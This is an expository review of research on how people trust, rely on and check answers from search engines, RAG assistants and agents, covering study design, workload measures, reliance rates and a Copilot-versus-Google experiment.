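# Users' Trust, Reliance and Mental Effort in the Move from Web Search to AI Assistants and Agents

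## Search engines, retrieval assistants and agents, and what is measured about their users

Information seeking means finding material that bears on a question and judging how good it is. On the web, people have long done this by typing a few words into a search engine, which returns a results page (a ranked list of links, each with a short extract called a snippet), and opening the links that look promising. Many people now ask an AI assistant instead, which fetches pages and writes an answer from them. Others give the whole task to an agent, which searches and browses in many steps before reporting back. Researchers in information retrieval and human-computer interaction study how this change affects the way people search, how far they trust the result, whether they check it and how hard they have to think.

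Specialists disagree about whether systems that write answers from retrieved pages will replace ranked search for ordinary users. Organisers put this question to participants before a September 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues, reports 16 noes and 13 yeses among 30 replies, though some on each side hedged.

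### How each system works

Before anyone searches, programs called crawlers collect web pages, and the search engine builds an index of the pages that contain each word. When a query arrives, the engine looks up matching pages and ranks them by estimated relevance and importance. Google's PageRank algorithm, for example, rated a page by the links it received from other highly rated pages. Advertising also affects what people see, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research*. The engine returns a ranked list, but the user still has to open the documents, find the relevant passages and put them together. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) presents this remaining work as the main reason to build a different kind of system.

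A plain chatbot is a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. It composes its answers from patterns learned in training, without looking anything up. It has no information about events after its training, and it can describe a hotel that does not exist as fluently as one that does. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) notes that people still mistake generative AI for a kind of information retrieval. With a plain chatbot, that mistake matters in practice because there is no source page for the user to open.

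A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) assistant works in two phases. A search component finds documents that match the user's request, and a language model then writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Chat were early public examples. Retrieval gives the model newer material than its training did and gives the reader sources to check, but it doesn't guarantee a right answer. The search may return the wrong pages, or the pages may conflict with what the model learned in training, and the answer may then follow either one.

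An agent searches in a loop. Its language model drafts a plan, issues a query, processes the results and uses them to choose the next step, such as a new query or a visit to a particular page. The simplest RAG assistants, by contrast, retrieve only once, before they start writing. Zhang and colleagues argue that search agents will become the dominant way to look for information, but they acknowledge that an early error in chained retrieval can carry through every later step.

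An agent also does not use search results the way a person would. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a study of retrieval-based question answering in which highly ranked passages without the answer lowered a model's accuracy, while random passages raised it by up to 35% in some configurations. Someone who guesses where an agent went wrong by imagining their own mistakes may therefore guess incorrectly.

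Some products fit more than one of these categories. In August 2026, *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* (Byers, 2026) announced that Google's AI Mode, which could already compare flights and draft an itinerary, would also track fares and book hotels. The booking feature began in the United States with ten partners, according to *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout* (Rijo, 2026). The same product can now act as an assistant for one task and as an agent for another. ChatGPT has also run both with and without web search, so readers can't tell from a brand name alone which kind of system a study's participants used.

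### A three-day trip, step by step

In *From SERPs to Agents*, Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026) used the planning of a three-day trip as a test case. It is a good one because no existing page contains a particular traveller's itinerary, so someone has to assemble it. They built a RAG assistant and an agent on OpenAI's service, limiting the assistant to a single step of retrieval and letting the agent plan and search over several. Hagen and colleagues prefer RAG when someone must create the answer from several documents, but consider a ranked list more effective when one document already contains it.

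Suppose a person wants to spend three days in Lisbon in October, on a fixed budget, with a parent who cannot manage steep streets. The work of planning the trip divides roughly as follows.

| Step | Results page | RAG assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording the query | Person, one piece at a time | Person describes the trip; system writes the search queries | Person writes a brief; system writes and revises the queries |
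| Choosing sources | System ranks, person picks | System | System, over many rounds |
| Reading | Person | System reads the pages, person reads the answer | System reads the pages, person reads the report |
| Comparing | Person | Mostly system | System, which also drops options along the way |
| Checking | Person | Person, if anyone | System may check some facts; person, if anyone, checks the outcome |
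| Deciding | Person | Person, from options the system selected | Person approves, or system acts within its permissions |

With a search engine, the traveller must split the trip into separate searches, such as hotels by district, tram routes and a museum's opening days. The traveller either leaves the parent's bad knees out of the queries or includes them awkwardly, and has to keep them in mind while reading the results. With a RAG assistant, the traveller can describe the whole situation in one paragraph and get a plan for each day, but no longer sees what the system retrieved and left out, or why it recommended one hotel over another.

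The agent goes further by changing the plan as it searches. Its first search might show that riverside hotels exceed the budget, so it switches to another district and looks up the new tram times. By the time the traveller reads the plan, the agent has already chosen the district, and the traveller can object only after realising that there was a choice.

Marcia Bates, an information scientist, proposed a scale for this in 1990, running from no system involvement in a search to a top level at which the system searches on its own and reports either its actions or just the results. Hagen and colleagues, who revive the scale for RAG, point out that Bates assumed user involvement falls as system involvement rises. That fits reading and comparing well enough, but it fits checking badly, because it can happen that neither the user nor the system checks. A RAG assistant does not confirm for the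 traveller that the museum opens on Monday. Its citations make the answer look trustworthy, and Hagen and colleagues worry that this discourages people from confirming anything themselves.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They separated four functions that can be automated: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A search engine mainly automates acquisition. A RAG assistant adds analysis, and an agent can also select and carry out actions. Each system therefore changes the user's work as well as reducing it.

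### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trusting a system from relying on it, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. (An "agent" here is any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf.) Reliance is behaviour, in this case whether the traveller follows the plan, checks it or throws it away.

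Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude such as trust, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances permit. A person may therefore trust a system but not use it, because they have no time to switch it on or because using it takes more effort than it saves. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also lists reasons to rely on a system that have little to do with trusting it, such as saving time or reducing workload. The Lisbon traveller may doubt the recommended hotel and book it anyway, because it is eleven at night and they would otherwise have to read forty more listings.

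For the diary study *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked people to learn about nutrition over eight days with either ChatGPT or Google Search. In three of the 98 ChatGPT entries they analysed, participants said they intended to verify an answer but did not describe doing so. One participant was unsure whether an answer was accurate because the data behind it was probably from 2023. Three entries are very few, and a diary can omit a quick check, but these entries still show why a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what people did.

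People can rely on automation too much or too little. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. When a system gives answers, over-reliance means accepting wrong output and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. A traveller over-relies by going to a closed museum because the plan listed it as open, and under-relies by ignoring a correct tram time and paying for a taxi. Ibrahim and colleagues also count delegating something a person should not have delegated as over-reliance. This wider definition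 matters more once agents can spend money.

Neither label applies until someone knows whether the output was right. A study that records only acceptance cannot separate good judgement from luck, because a traveller who checks nothing and happens to receive a perfect plan accepts it just as one who examined it closely does. Itineraries are even harder to judge, because one may contain thirty statements of which twenty-seven are true, and some claims, such as which district is "the nicest", have no correct answer.

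Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Trust can be right on average but wrong for particular tasks. For example, an assistant might get 90% of opening hours and 60% of hotel prices right, while a traveller who asks about both equally often expects 75% of the answers on each topic to be correct. The traveller is right about the assistant's overall accuracy, but trusts the prices too much and the opening hours too little. Lee and See would say that this trust lacks functional specificity, meaning that it doesn't distinguish between the system's functions. They also use the term resolution for how much trust changes when capability changes. If the assistant's accuracy on prices fell from 90% to 60% and the traveller's confidence fell only from 80% to 75%, resolution would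 be poor. Trust can also lag behind changes in capability, which is a problem when companies update their models every few weeks.

### Mental effort, and where it goes

Cognitive load is the total mental effort that a task demands. People have always found ways to reduce it. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) quotes a standard definition of cognitive offloading by the psychologists Risko and Gilbert, which is essentially the use of physical action to reduce the processing a task requires. Examples include counting on one's fingers, setting a reminder and tilting one's head to read rotated text. Search engines extended offloading to memory, since people could remember where to find a fact instead of the fact itself. Mittal and colleagues argue that generative AI extends it again, to selecting, evaluating and verifying information.

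Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A person looking for the cheaper hotel uses ordinary cognition to compare prices, and metacognition to wonder whether they have compared them properly and decide to look again. In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023) compare a user of generative AI to a manager who delegates to a team. The manager has to know what they want, break it into tasks, judge the work that comes back and decide whether delegating was sensible. The effort this takes is called metacognitive load. It is part of cognitive load, but the two can change separately. For example, typing a request takes more effort than speaking it but hardly any more self-monitoring.

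A tool can reduce how much a user has to read while making the result harder to judge. Someone who opens six pages about Lisbon hotels learns along the way which page was an advertisement, which was five years old and where two of them disagreed. People don't set out to collect these facts, but they need them to judge a plan. A traveller who reads an assistant's answer instead misses most of this evidence. They have to work out which of the answer's thirty statements to doubt, open the sources behind them, and estimate their own ability to spot a mistake about a city they have never visited.

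Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a general shift from producing content to evaluating it, which requires people to have well-calibrated confidence in their own judgement. Drawing on psychology, they add that information that is easy to process prompts less further thought than information that is hard to process. A smooth, well-organised itinerary therefore needs more scrutiny than a pile of untidy web pages but is less likely to get it. Their argument is theoretical, with much of its support from programming, design and older decision aids, and they deliberately excluded search engines, so it is still a hypothesis to test for web search.

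Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, list a large reduction in cognitive load among the advantages of research agents. Both views could be correct, because an agent automates the laborious search steps that Zhang and colleagues have in mind but leaves the user with the judging that Tankelevitch and colleagues describe. A low effort rating is therefore hard to interpret. The traveller may report little effort because the system did the job well, or because nobody checked the plan.

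The question for user studies is therefore whether people trust a system more, check it less and think less when it takes over a step, and whether these changes fit how often it is right. It is sensible to stop checking tram times from a source that almost never gets them wrong, but that accuracy is not a reason to stop checking its hotel prices. Researchers have so far studied this question mostly in chat. In a talk summarised in *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search* (2026), Rob Capra observed that work on how people use and verify AI answers had largely examined systems that take one turn at a time and have little access to outside tools, while agents that plan and act over many steps had advanced rapidly within a year.

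## How the comparisons are designed

To learn whether people check less when a system does their reading, researchers compare how people use different systems. In a between-subjects study, they randomly assign each participant to one system, such as a results page or a RAG assistant, and compare the groups. In a within-subjects study, every participant uses both systems, and the researchers compare each person's results with one system to their results with the other.

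In a between-subjects design, each participant uses only one system, so using one can't affect how they use another. For example, someone who has just caught an assistant inventing a hotel might search the web more carefully afterwards. But people also differ in ways unrelated to the system, such as how fast they type, how much they distrust what they see on a screen, and whether they tend to choose high numbers on questionnaires. Random assignment evens out these differences on average, but in groups of ten or fifteen, chance can easily put most of the sceptics in one group.

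In a within-subjects design, each participant uses both systems, which removes the effect of stable differences between people. A slow typist is slow with both systems, so the slowness cancels out when the researcher subtracts one time from the other. *StudyAlign* (2025), which presents software for running user studies, describes the usual procedure. Participants read a briefing and a short task description, use one interface, and answer a questionnaire on workload and usability. They then do the same with the other interface and finish with background questions and open comments.

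### How many people each design needs

Much of the appeal of the within-subjects design is that it needs fewer people. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a RAG assistant lowers workload on the NASA-TLX, a six-item questionnaire scored here from 0 to 100. (The numbers are invented.) Scores have a standard deviation, σ, of 20 points, and the smallest difference worth finding, δ, is 8 points. The researcher accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the 8 points if they are real. Those two choices enter the formula as 1.96 and 0.84, values from the normal distribution. For two equal groups, the total number of people is:

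N(between) = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 4 × 7.84 × 400 / 64 = 196

The within-subjects formula also needs the correlation, ρ, between a person's two scores. It is high when people who report a heavy workload with one system also report a heavy one with the other. With a correlation of 0.6:

N(within) = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − ρ) × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 0.4 × 400 / 64 = 39.2, or 40 people

Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, gives a shortcut that links the two sample sizes: N(within) = N(between) × (1 − ρ) / 2. The formula divides by two because each person supplies two scores, and ρ is the correlation between those scores. Even if ρ were zero, the within-subjects study would need only 98 people. The shortcut ignores a difference in degrees of freedom between the two tests, as the online statistics text *Chapter 4 Repeated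 Measures ANOVA* notes, so an exact calculation adds a few people to each design.

Real samples are often smaller than either number. In 2016, Caine surveyed papers from CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. The median sample was 20 people, according to *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026), and the most common was 12, according to *A Guide to Evaluating the Experience of Media and Arts Technology* (2023). Under the assumptions above, a study in which 20 people use both systems has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points. If the same 20 people are split into two groups, the difference has to be about 25 points for the same chance of detection. So even when a small between-subjects study reports "no difference in workload", a large difference may exist.

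### Order and carry-over

The drawback is that one session has to follow the other. If everyone uses the search engine first and the assistant second, practice can improve their results with the assistant and tiredness can worsen them. Researchers therefore vary the order across participants, which is called counterbalancing, though not all of them do. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022), a review of experiments on how programmers understand code, counted 69 within-subjects designs and 25 between-subjects ones. Only 45 of the 69 randomised or counterbalanced their tasks.

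The tasks have to change too, because someone who has just planned a three-day trip to Lisbon can't plan the same trip afresh with another tool. A common solution is a Latin square, a grid in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column. The grid below combines one square for tools with another for tasks: planning a trip (A), choosing a heat pump (B) and looking into a health claim (C).

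| Group | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Results page, task A | RAG assistant, task B | Agent, task C |
| 2 | RAG assistant, task C | Agent, task A | Results page, task B |
| 3 | Agent, task B | Results page, task C | RAG assistant, task A |

Every tool appears once in each session and once with each task, so an easy task or fatigue in the third session does not favour any of them. However, the results page is still the only tool that ever comes immediately before the RAG assistant. Adding three groups that use the tools in the reverse order of each row fixes this, and the researcher then recruits participants in multiples of six.

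Even perfect counterbalancing cancels order effects only if they are equal in both directions. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) shows this for two conditions. If everyone gets faster by the same amount in the second session, whichever system they use, the gain cancels, but it doesn't if using one system first affects the second session more than using the other first does.

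In another invented example, people who come to the task fresh open 6 web pages with a search engine and 2 with a RAG assistant, so the true difference is 4. If the assistant gives a wrong opening time, people who used it first become wary and open 8 pages when they move on to the search engine. Searching first doesn't change how people use the assistant, so those who started with the search engine still open 2 pages with the assistant.

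| | Results page | RAG assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Second session | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 7 | 2 | 5 |

The researcher reports a difference of 5 pages instead of the true 4, despite perfect counterbalancing. If searching first had also made people open two extra pages with the assistant, the difference in the second session would have been 8 − 4 = 4 pages, and the estimate would have been correct.

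Ho and Min suggest comparing the two sessions as a check, and in this example the gap between 4 and 6 would be a warning. They also caution that chance can create such a gap or hide one. The check is weakest in small studies, where it is most needed. In a 40-person study, the first session compares only 20 people with 20 others, which is enough to detect a NASA-TLX difference of about 18 points.

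A washout period, which is a gap between sessions used in drug trials, helps with tiredness, but people will still remember the invented hotel a week later. Ho and Min also propose choosing each person's second system at random, so that some people use the same system twice. Researchers can then see what carried over by comparing people who used search twice with people who used the assistant first and then search. Ho and Min do not recommend counterbalanced designs for estimating average effects unless practical limits on recruitment or running the trial make them necessary. That seems right for trust, because one memorable mistake can affect it for the rest of the session, but it is probably too strict for measures such as query length.

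Questionnaires can also cause carryover effects. Ho and Min discuss an experiment by Clifford and colleagues in which people learned that foreign aid takes up less than 1% of the US federal budget, and then said whether this spending should rise or fall. The estimated effect of the information differed substantially depending on whether people had answered the same question beforehand. Participants who fill in a trust questionnaire after using the first system likewise learn what the study is about before they use the second.

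*QueryVis* (2020), an experiment on diagrams that explain database queries, justifies having each participant use more than one format by addressing practice, sensitisation (noticing a contrast because one has seen both versions) and carry-over separately. It accepts sensitisation because anyone reading the diagrams already knows the standard notation and would compare the two anyway. The same defence works for AI search, because most people who try an assistant have used a search engine for years. *QueryVis* also expects little carry-over from one format to the next, which is much harder to assume when one of the systems sometimes gives made-up answers.

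### What the measures record

Sandra Hart and colleagues at NASA developed the NASA-TLX in the 1980s, originally for aviation. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original scoring, they also go through all 15 pairs of items and choose which of the two contributes more to workload. The number of times a person chooses an item, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight:

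Weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

The simpler "raw" score is the average of the six ratings. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, including 29 that compared the two methods. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and Hart concluded that "you can take your pick".

Both scores have two problems in studies of AI answers. First, people rate their own performance, and a poor rating raises the workload score. A traveller who is happy with a wrong itinerary therefore reports a lower workload than one who spots the mistake. Second, none of the six items directly measures how hard it was to tell whether an answer was right, so metacognitive load can affect the score only indirectly, through effort or frustration.

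Researchers also use the questionnaire inconsistently. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) examined 75 CHI papers. Only 14 reported using raw scoring and two reported using weights, while 20 compared single items without calculating an overall score. Babaei and colleagues advise against treating mental workload and cognitive load as the same thing, because the two come from different theories. They also cite a review in which two samples of people who did nothing but wait still scored 12.0 and 14.8, so a score of 30, for example, is hard to interpret by itself.

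Babaei and colleagues had 98 people type with a single key while groups of letters lit up in turn. Each step lasted one second for one group and half a second for the other. The fast group needed more than twice as many steps per character (11.81 against 5.64), but the two groups' workload ratings did not differ significantly (48 for the fast group, 52 for the slow group). Babaei and colleagues take this as a sign that the workload questionnaire is not sensitive enough.

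The numbers from Babaei and colleagues can be interpreted in other ways. Because the fast steps were half as long, typing a character took about 5.9 seconds in one group and 5.6 in the other, so the "hard" version may not have felt much harder. Each participant also experienced only one speed. Hart warns that people fit the scale to the range of experiences an experiment gives them, and two groups with different experiences may fit it differently. This is a reason to measure workload within-subjects, although Hart adds that a very different task just beforehand can shift a rating. Babaei and colleagues also tested this by putting an easy or a hard memory task before the typing. The ratings barely differed (49.9 against 50.6), but participants had been told to rate only the typing.

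Researchers can use an eye tracker to record mental effort without asking participants about it. Pupils widen slightly when people think harder, but they respond much more strongly to light, so researchers comparing a white results page with a dark chat window have to match the screens' brightness. Even then, pupil size can show that someone is working hard, but not whether they are reading, doubting or getting annoyed.

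Eye measures can also disagree with ratings. In *Which Experimental Design is Better Suited for VQA Tasks?*, Vriend, Vidyapu and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 12 people answering questions about pictures. Seeing the picture before knowing the question produced the highest NASA-TLX scores and the lowest accuracy. Yet the average time the eyes rested on one spot, another common sign of effort, did not differ significantly from that in any other arrangement. Matthews (2019) suggests that workload ratings may describe how people perceive themselves and be only loosely related to brain activity. Researchers who collect both ratings and eye measures should expect them to disagree sometimes, and should state beforehand which one they will use to answer the research question.

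Time is the easiest measure to log, but it is hard to interpret. A short session is as ambiguous as a low effort rating, and an agent may run for ten minutes while its user does something else. A useful log therefore records time spent waiting, reading and opening sources separately.

The number and length of queries show how people's strategies change, for example from entering a few keywords to describing a whole trip in a paragraph. Both are poor measures of effort, since people can dictate or paste a long request. With an agent, the researcher also has to separate the person's requests from the searches the agent runs on its own.

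On trust scales, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I trusted the system to complete the task". These ratings don't record what people did next, and they combine different tasks. Comparisons with search add their own problem, because people may have different things in mind when they rate trust. Someone rating a results page may be thinking of the search engine or the websites it led to, while someone rating a RAG assistant may be thinking of the model, the cited pages or the company. Unless the wording specifies which is meant, participants in the two conditions are not answering the same question.

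### Reliance rates

Researchers calculate over-reliance and under-reliance from different sets of answers:

Over-reliance rate = P(accept | wrong), the share of wrong answers that people accept

Under-reliance rate = P(reject | right), the share of right answers that people reject

Neither rate can be calculated from satisfaction, trust or average accuracy. In the invented example below, two groups each judge 100 answers from the same assistant, 80 of them correct.

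| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean satisfaction, out of 7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Mean trust, out of 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Assistant's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Right answers accepted | 80 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 84% |
| Over-reliance rate | 80% | 20% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 15% |

Group A accepts nearly every answer, while group B catches most of the errors but also rejects some correct answers. The two groups give the same questionnaire responses and make the same share of correct decisions, so neither measure distinguishes them. An acceptance rate that matches the assistant's accuracy also doesn't show that people can tell correct answers from wrong ones. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, people who accept 80% of its answers at random will, on average, still accept 80% of the wrong ones.

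To test whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to measure trust in each answer separately. They might ask participants how likely each answer is to be correct, then check what share of the answers rated at 90% were correct. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a behavioural version, which plots how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are correct.

Acceptance is itself ambiguous, because a person may agree with an answer they already believed. Some researchers therefore ask for an initial answer, show the system's answer, and count how often people switch to it. For numbers they can use the "weight of advice":

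Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (system's answer − initial answer)

If someone guesses that a hotel costs €100, the assistant suggests €160 and the person settles on €145, the weight is 45/60, or 0.75. These measures suit studies where the AI comments on a decision. They suit search less well because people usually search when they don't have an answer yet. Making them guess first may also prompt them to check more.

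Reliance is also harder to measure in long answers because a person may use only part of one, such as the hotel from an itinerary but not the tram times. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a varying "unit of reliance". Researchers can choose a few checkable statements in advance and score each one separately, but this doesn't measure reliance on the rest of the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend recording clicks on sources and follow-up questions, which show whether a person checked an answer before accepting it.

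### Choosing the systems and the errors

A study can use a live product, such as ChatGPT or Google, or a fixed system that the researcher controls. People use the live product at home, but two participants who ask the same thing may get different answers, and the company may change the product during data collection. A fixed system can give everyone the same answer with the same citations. However, if the researcher wrote the answers in advance, participants can't ask follow-up questions, which removes much of what makes an assistant different from a web page.

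Researchers face a similar choice between errors the assistant makes naturally and errors they plant. Natural errors are realistic but scarce. If 40 people each put four questions to an assistant that is right 95% of the time, they will see about eight wrong answers in total. If they accept six of them, the over-reliance rate is 75%, but even if the eight answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%. Planting errors lets researchers control how many there are and know where they are. However, an invented error may be easier or harder to spot than one a model makes, and if half the answers are wrong, participants would be right to stop trusting the assistant. Readers therefore need to know both the error rate and what the errors looked like.

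Researchers also have to decide whether participants may choose their tool. Assigning tools at random lets researchers measure how a tool affects people, including those who would never have picked it for that task. When participants choose for themselves, researchers learn who picks which tool, but if those who pick the assistant trust it more, they may already have trusted it more before the study began. A study can combine both designs by assigning tools at random for the first tasks and letting participants choose for the last one.

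Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above the links, so the search condition may no longer be search alone. A participant told to "use Google" may read an answer generated from retrieved pages without opening any of them. The study then compares one RAG assistant with another and can miss a real difference between assistants and results pages. Researchers can hide the summaries, record who saw them, or build a results page from a search service that returns only links and extracts. A custom page makes the comparison cleaner but is less like the one people know.

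The system a researcher tests will probably be out of date by the time the study is published. The journal received the paper by Babaei and colleagues in June 2024 and published it online in May 2025. A language model may have several successors in those eleven months. The error rate becomes outdated first. Reliance rates may stay valid longer because they describe what people do when an answer is wrong, but they also depend on what the errors look like. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors get harder to detect as systems improve, because the output is more convincing.

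These changes can have opposite effects. Suppose an older assistant is wrong 20% of the time and people accept half of its errors, so 10% of all its answers mislead someone. A newer one is wrong 5% of the time, but its errors are subtler and people accept 70% of them. The over-reliance rate has risen from 50% to 70%, while the share of all answers that mislead someone has fallen from 10% to 3.5%. A study that reports only one of these figures will misrepresent progress. It also needs to name the model, the dates and the search settings, and ideally to publish the answers participants saw.

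### UXLab, a platform for comparing systems

It takes a lot of work to build a results page, a RAG assistant and an agent that look alike and record the same data. General experiment software such as *StudyAlign* manages participants and questionnaires, but researchers must supply the search system themselves. UXLab, the open-source platform Zerhoudi and Granitzer used for their trip-planning comparison, provides the search system as well.

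UXLab relies mainly on connectors, small pieces of code that each translate between the platform and one outside service. When a participant submits a request, UXLab's server passes it to the connector for the current condition, which puts it into the form the service expects, sends it and translates the reply. The service can be a search engine, OpenAI's models or a model running on the researcher's own computer. Participants keep the same screen throughout, so the researcher can change the system behind it without adding a difference in layout between the conditions. To add a new system, a programmer writes one new connector.

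In UXLab, researchers build a study in a web dashboard from blocks, which can be text pages, questionnaires, tasks or conditions. For a within-subjects study, they put the conditions in one block and select "Counterbalance", and UXLab assigns the orders. For a between-subjects study, they duplicate the whole study, change the system in the copy and randomly assign participants to one of the two versions. A pause block can delay the next part of a study by several days to allow a washout period. UXLab records time-stamped interactions and questionnaire answers and exports them as a single spreadsheet file. Zerhoudi and Granitzer set up their eight-person trial in under two hours.

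*ECHO* (Liu, Dinesh and Yu, 2026) describes a similar platform for chat and web search. It logs the full text of prompts and replies, when people start and stop typing, and the rank of every search result they click. It can also show a short questionnaire mid-task, for instance after a set number of prompts, to measure trust or confusion before people know how the task turned out. Its chat window passes prompts to a language model, and search is a separate task, so its standard comparison is between a plain chatbot and a results page. UXLab also includes RAG assistants and agents as conditions.

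UXLab can save an entire study as one JSON file for other researchers to import. Zerhoudi and Granitzer write that this lets them replicate the study "identically". The tasks, questionnaires and order of conditions will be the same, but the results may come from a different model or search index if a supplier has changed or withdrawn a commercial model, or if a live index has changed. Zerhoudi and Granitzer name OpenAI as the supplier for their own trial but don't name the model. To repeat a study more closely, researchers would have to connect UXLab to a model and a document collection stored on their own machines, and keep copies of both.

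## Experiments in which the same people use a search engine and an AI assistant

In *From Queries to Prompts* (2025), Zubair, Alhassan and Bello asked 24 students and staff from universities in Northwest England to look things up with both Google and Microsoft Copilot. Copilot is a RAG assistant because it can search the web and cite pages. The researchers don't name the model it ran on. Each participant did four tasks, two with each tool. Two of the four were fact-finding tasks with a single short answer: the name of Lisbon's oldest bookshop, and the least populated island in the Caribbean. In the other two, which the researchers call browsing tasks, participants gathered advice on training for a first marathon and on growing fruit and vegetables in a new garden.

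Participants used the tool in one browser window and typed their answer in another. An eye tracker measured their pupils, and they filled in the NASA-TLX after each task. The researchers used four orders so that each tool came first equally often within each type of task. Fact-finding always came before browsing, to keep the longer browsing tasks from affecting the short fact-finding ones. Copilot and Google can therefore be compared fairly within each type of task. Comparisons between the two types are less reliable, because people were more practised, and perhaps more tired, when they did the browsing tasks.

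The table gives averages for the 22 people in the analysis. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two tools had the same effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Facts: Copilot | Facts: Google | p | Browsing: Copilot | Browsing: Google | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in first query or prompt | 7.50 | 5.31 | 0.008 | 14.95 | 7.77 | 0.023 |
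| NASA-TLX, 0 to 100 | 19.47 | 12.91 | 0.12 | 35.98 | 43.79 | 0.05 |
| Time, seconds | 63.60 | 53.53 | 0.37 | 203.92 | 226.79 | 0.37 |
| Pupil diameter, mm | 2.62 | 2.61 | 0.70 | 2.58 | 2.60 | 0.16 |

Zubair and colleagues found that average overall workload was higher with Copilot than with the search engine in fact-finding and lower in browsing, but neither difference was significant. The browsing result was right on the threshold, and the researchers count it as non-significant. In their abstract, they still write that generative AI imposed a higher cognitive load in fact-finding and a lower one in browsing. Among the six NASA-TLX items, only frustration in fact-finding differed significantly, with Copilot rated as more frustrating (p = 0.03).

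Even that result is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.03 would normally be, because it is one of twelve comparisons (six items for each of two types of task). If the tools were equivalent and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. People's answers to the six items tend to be correlated, so the real chance is lower, but the result could still easily be luck. The interviews do make it more believable. Several participants disliked having to read a long reply when they only wanted a quick fact, and one described generative AI tools as "painstakingly" slow.

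The researchers also argue that all their measures of load lean in the same direction. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who finds a task annoying will probably rate several items higher. The differences in pupil size were 0.01 and 0.02 millimetres, which a slightly brighter page could produce.

However, the study was too small to rule out a real difference in workload. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, a study in which 22 people use both tools has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points, and the observed differences were 6.6 and 7.8. The claim in the abstract is that the effect of the tool depends on the task, but the researchers didn't report testing this directly. They could have done so by calculating each person's Copilot score minus their Google score for each task, then subtracting the browsing difference from the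 fact-finding difference. Using the average scores, the result is 6.56 − (−7.81), or about 14 points, which is larger than either difference alone and might have been significant.

The data give some support to the idea that Copilot is more frustrating for looking up quick facts. They suggest, but don't establish, that it makes open-ended tasks easier. Familiarity may also have affected the results, because 23 of the 24 participants used a search engine every day and only four used generative AI daily. The researchers didn't report whether people's answers were right, which matters for a question like the one about the Caribbean, where the answer depends on whether uninhabited islets count.

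### From keywords to long prompts

The firmest result in the table is that first prompts to Copilot were about 40% longer than first Google queries in fact-finding and nearly twice as long in browsing. Zubair and colleagues note that researchers who analysed AltaVista and Excite search logs in 1998 found an average of fewer than three words per query. Participants in Zubair and colleagues' own study typed more than that even into Google, perhaps partly because they had just read a description of the task.

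Participants said that with a search engine they picked out key terms and avoided "fluff", which they thought would obscure the results. With an assistant, they said they wrote as if talking to someone, sometimes adding "please" and "thank you", and gave as much background as they could. One participant said that more context makes an AI tool's results more useful, while "it is the opposite with Google".

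The study probably understates the change, because it excluded one person who used the task descriptions as input instead of composing queries, and it measured only the first thing each person typed. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to see how people formulate requests, but pasting in a whole assignment is also a strategy, and it works much better with an assistant than with a search engine. In *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (2025), Guan and Wang report that two of their five participants did this with Bing Copilot, and two others clicked on prompts that Copilot suggested.

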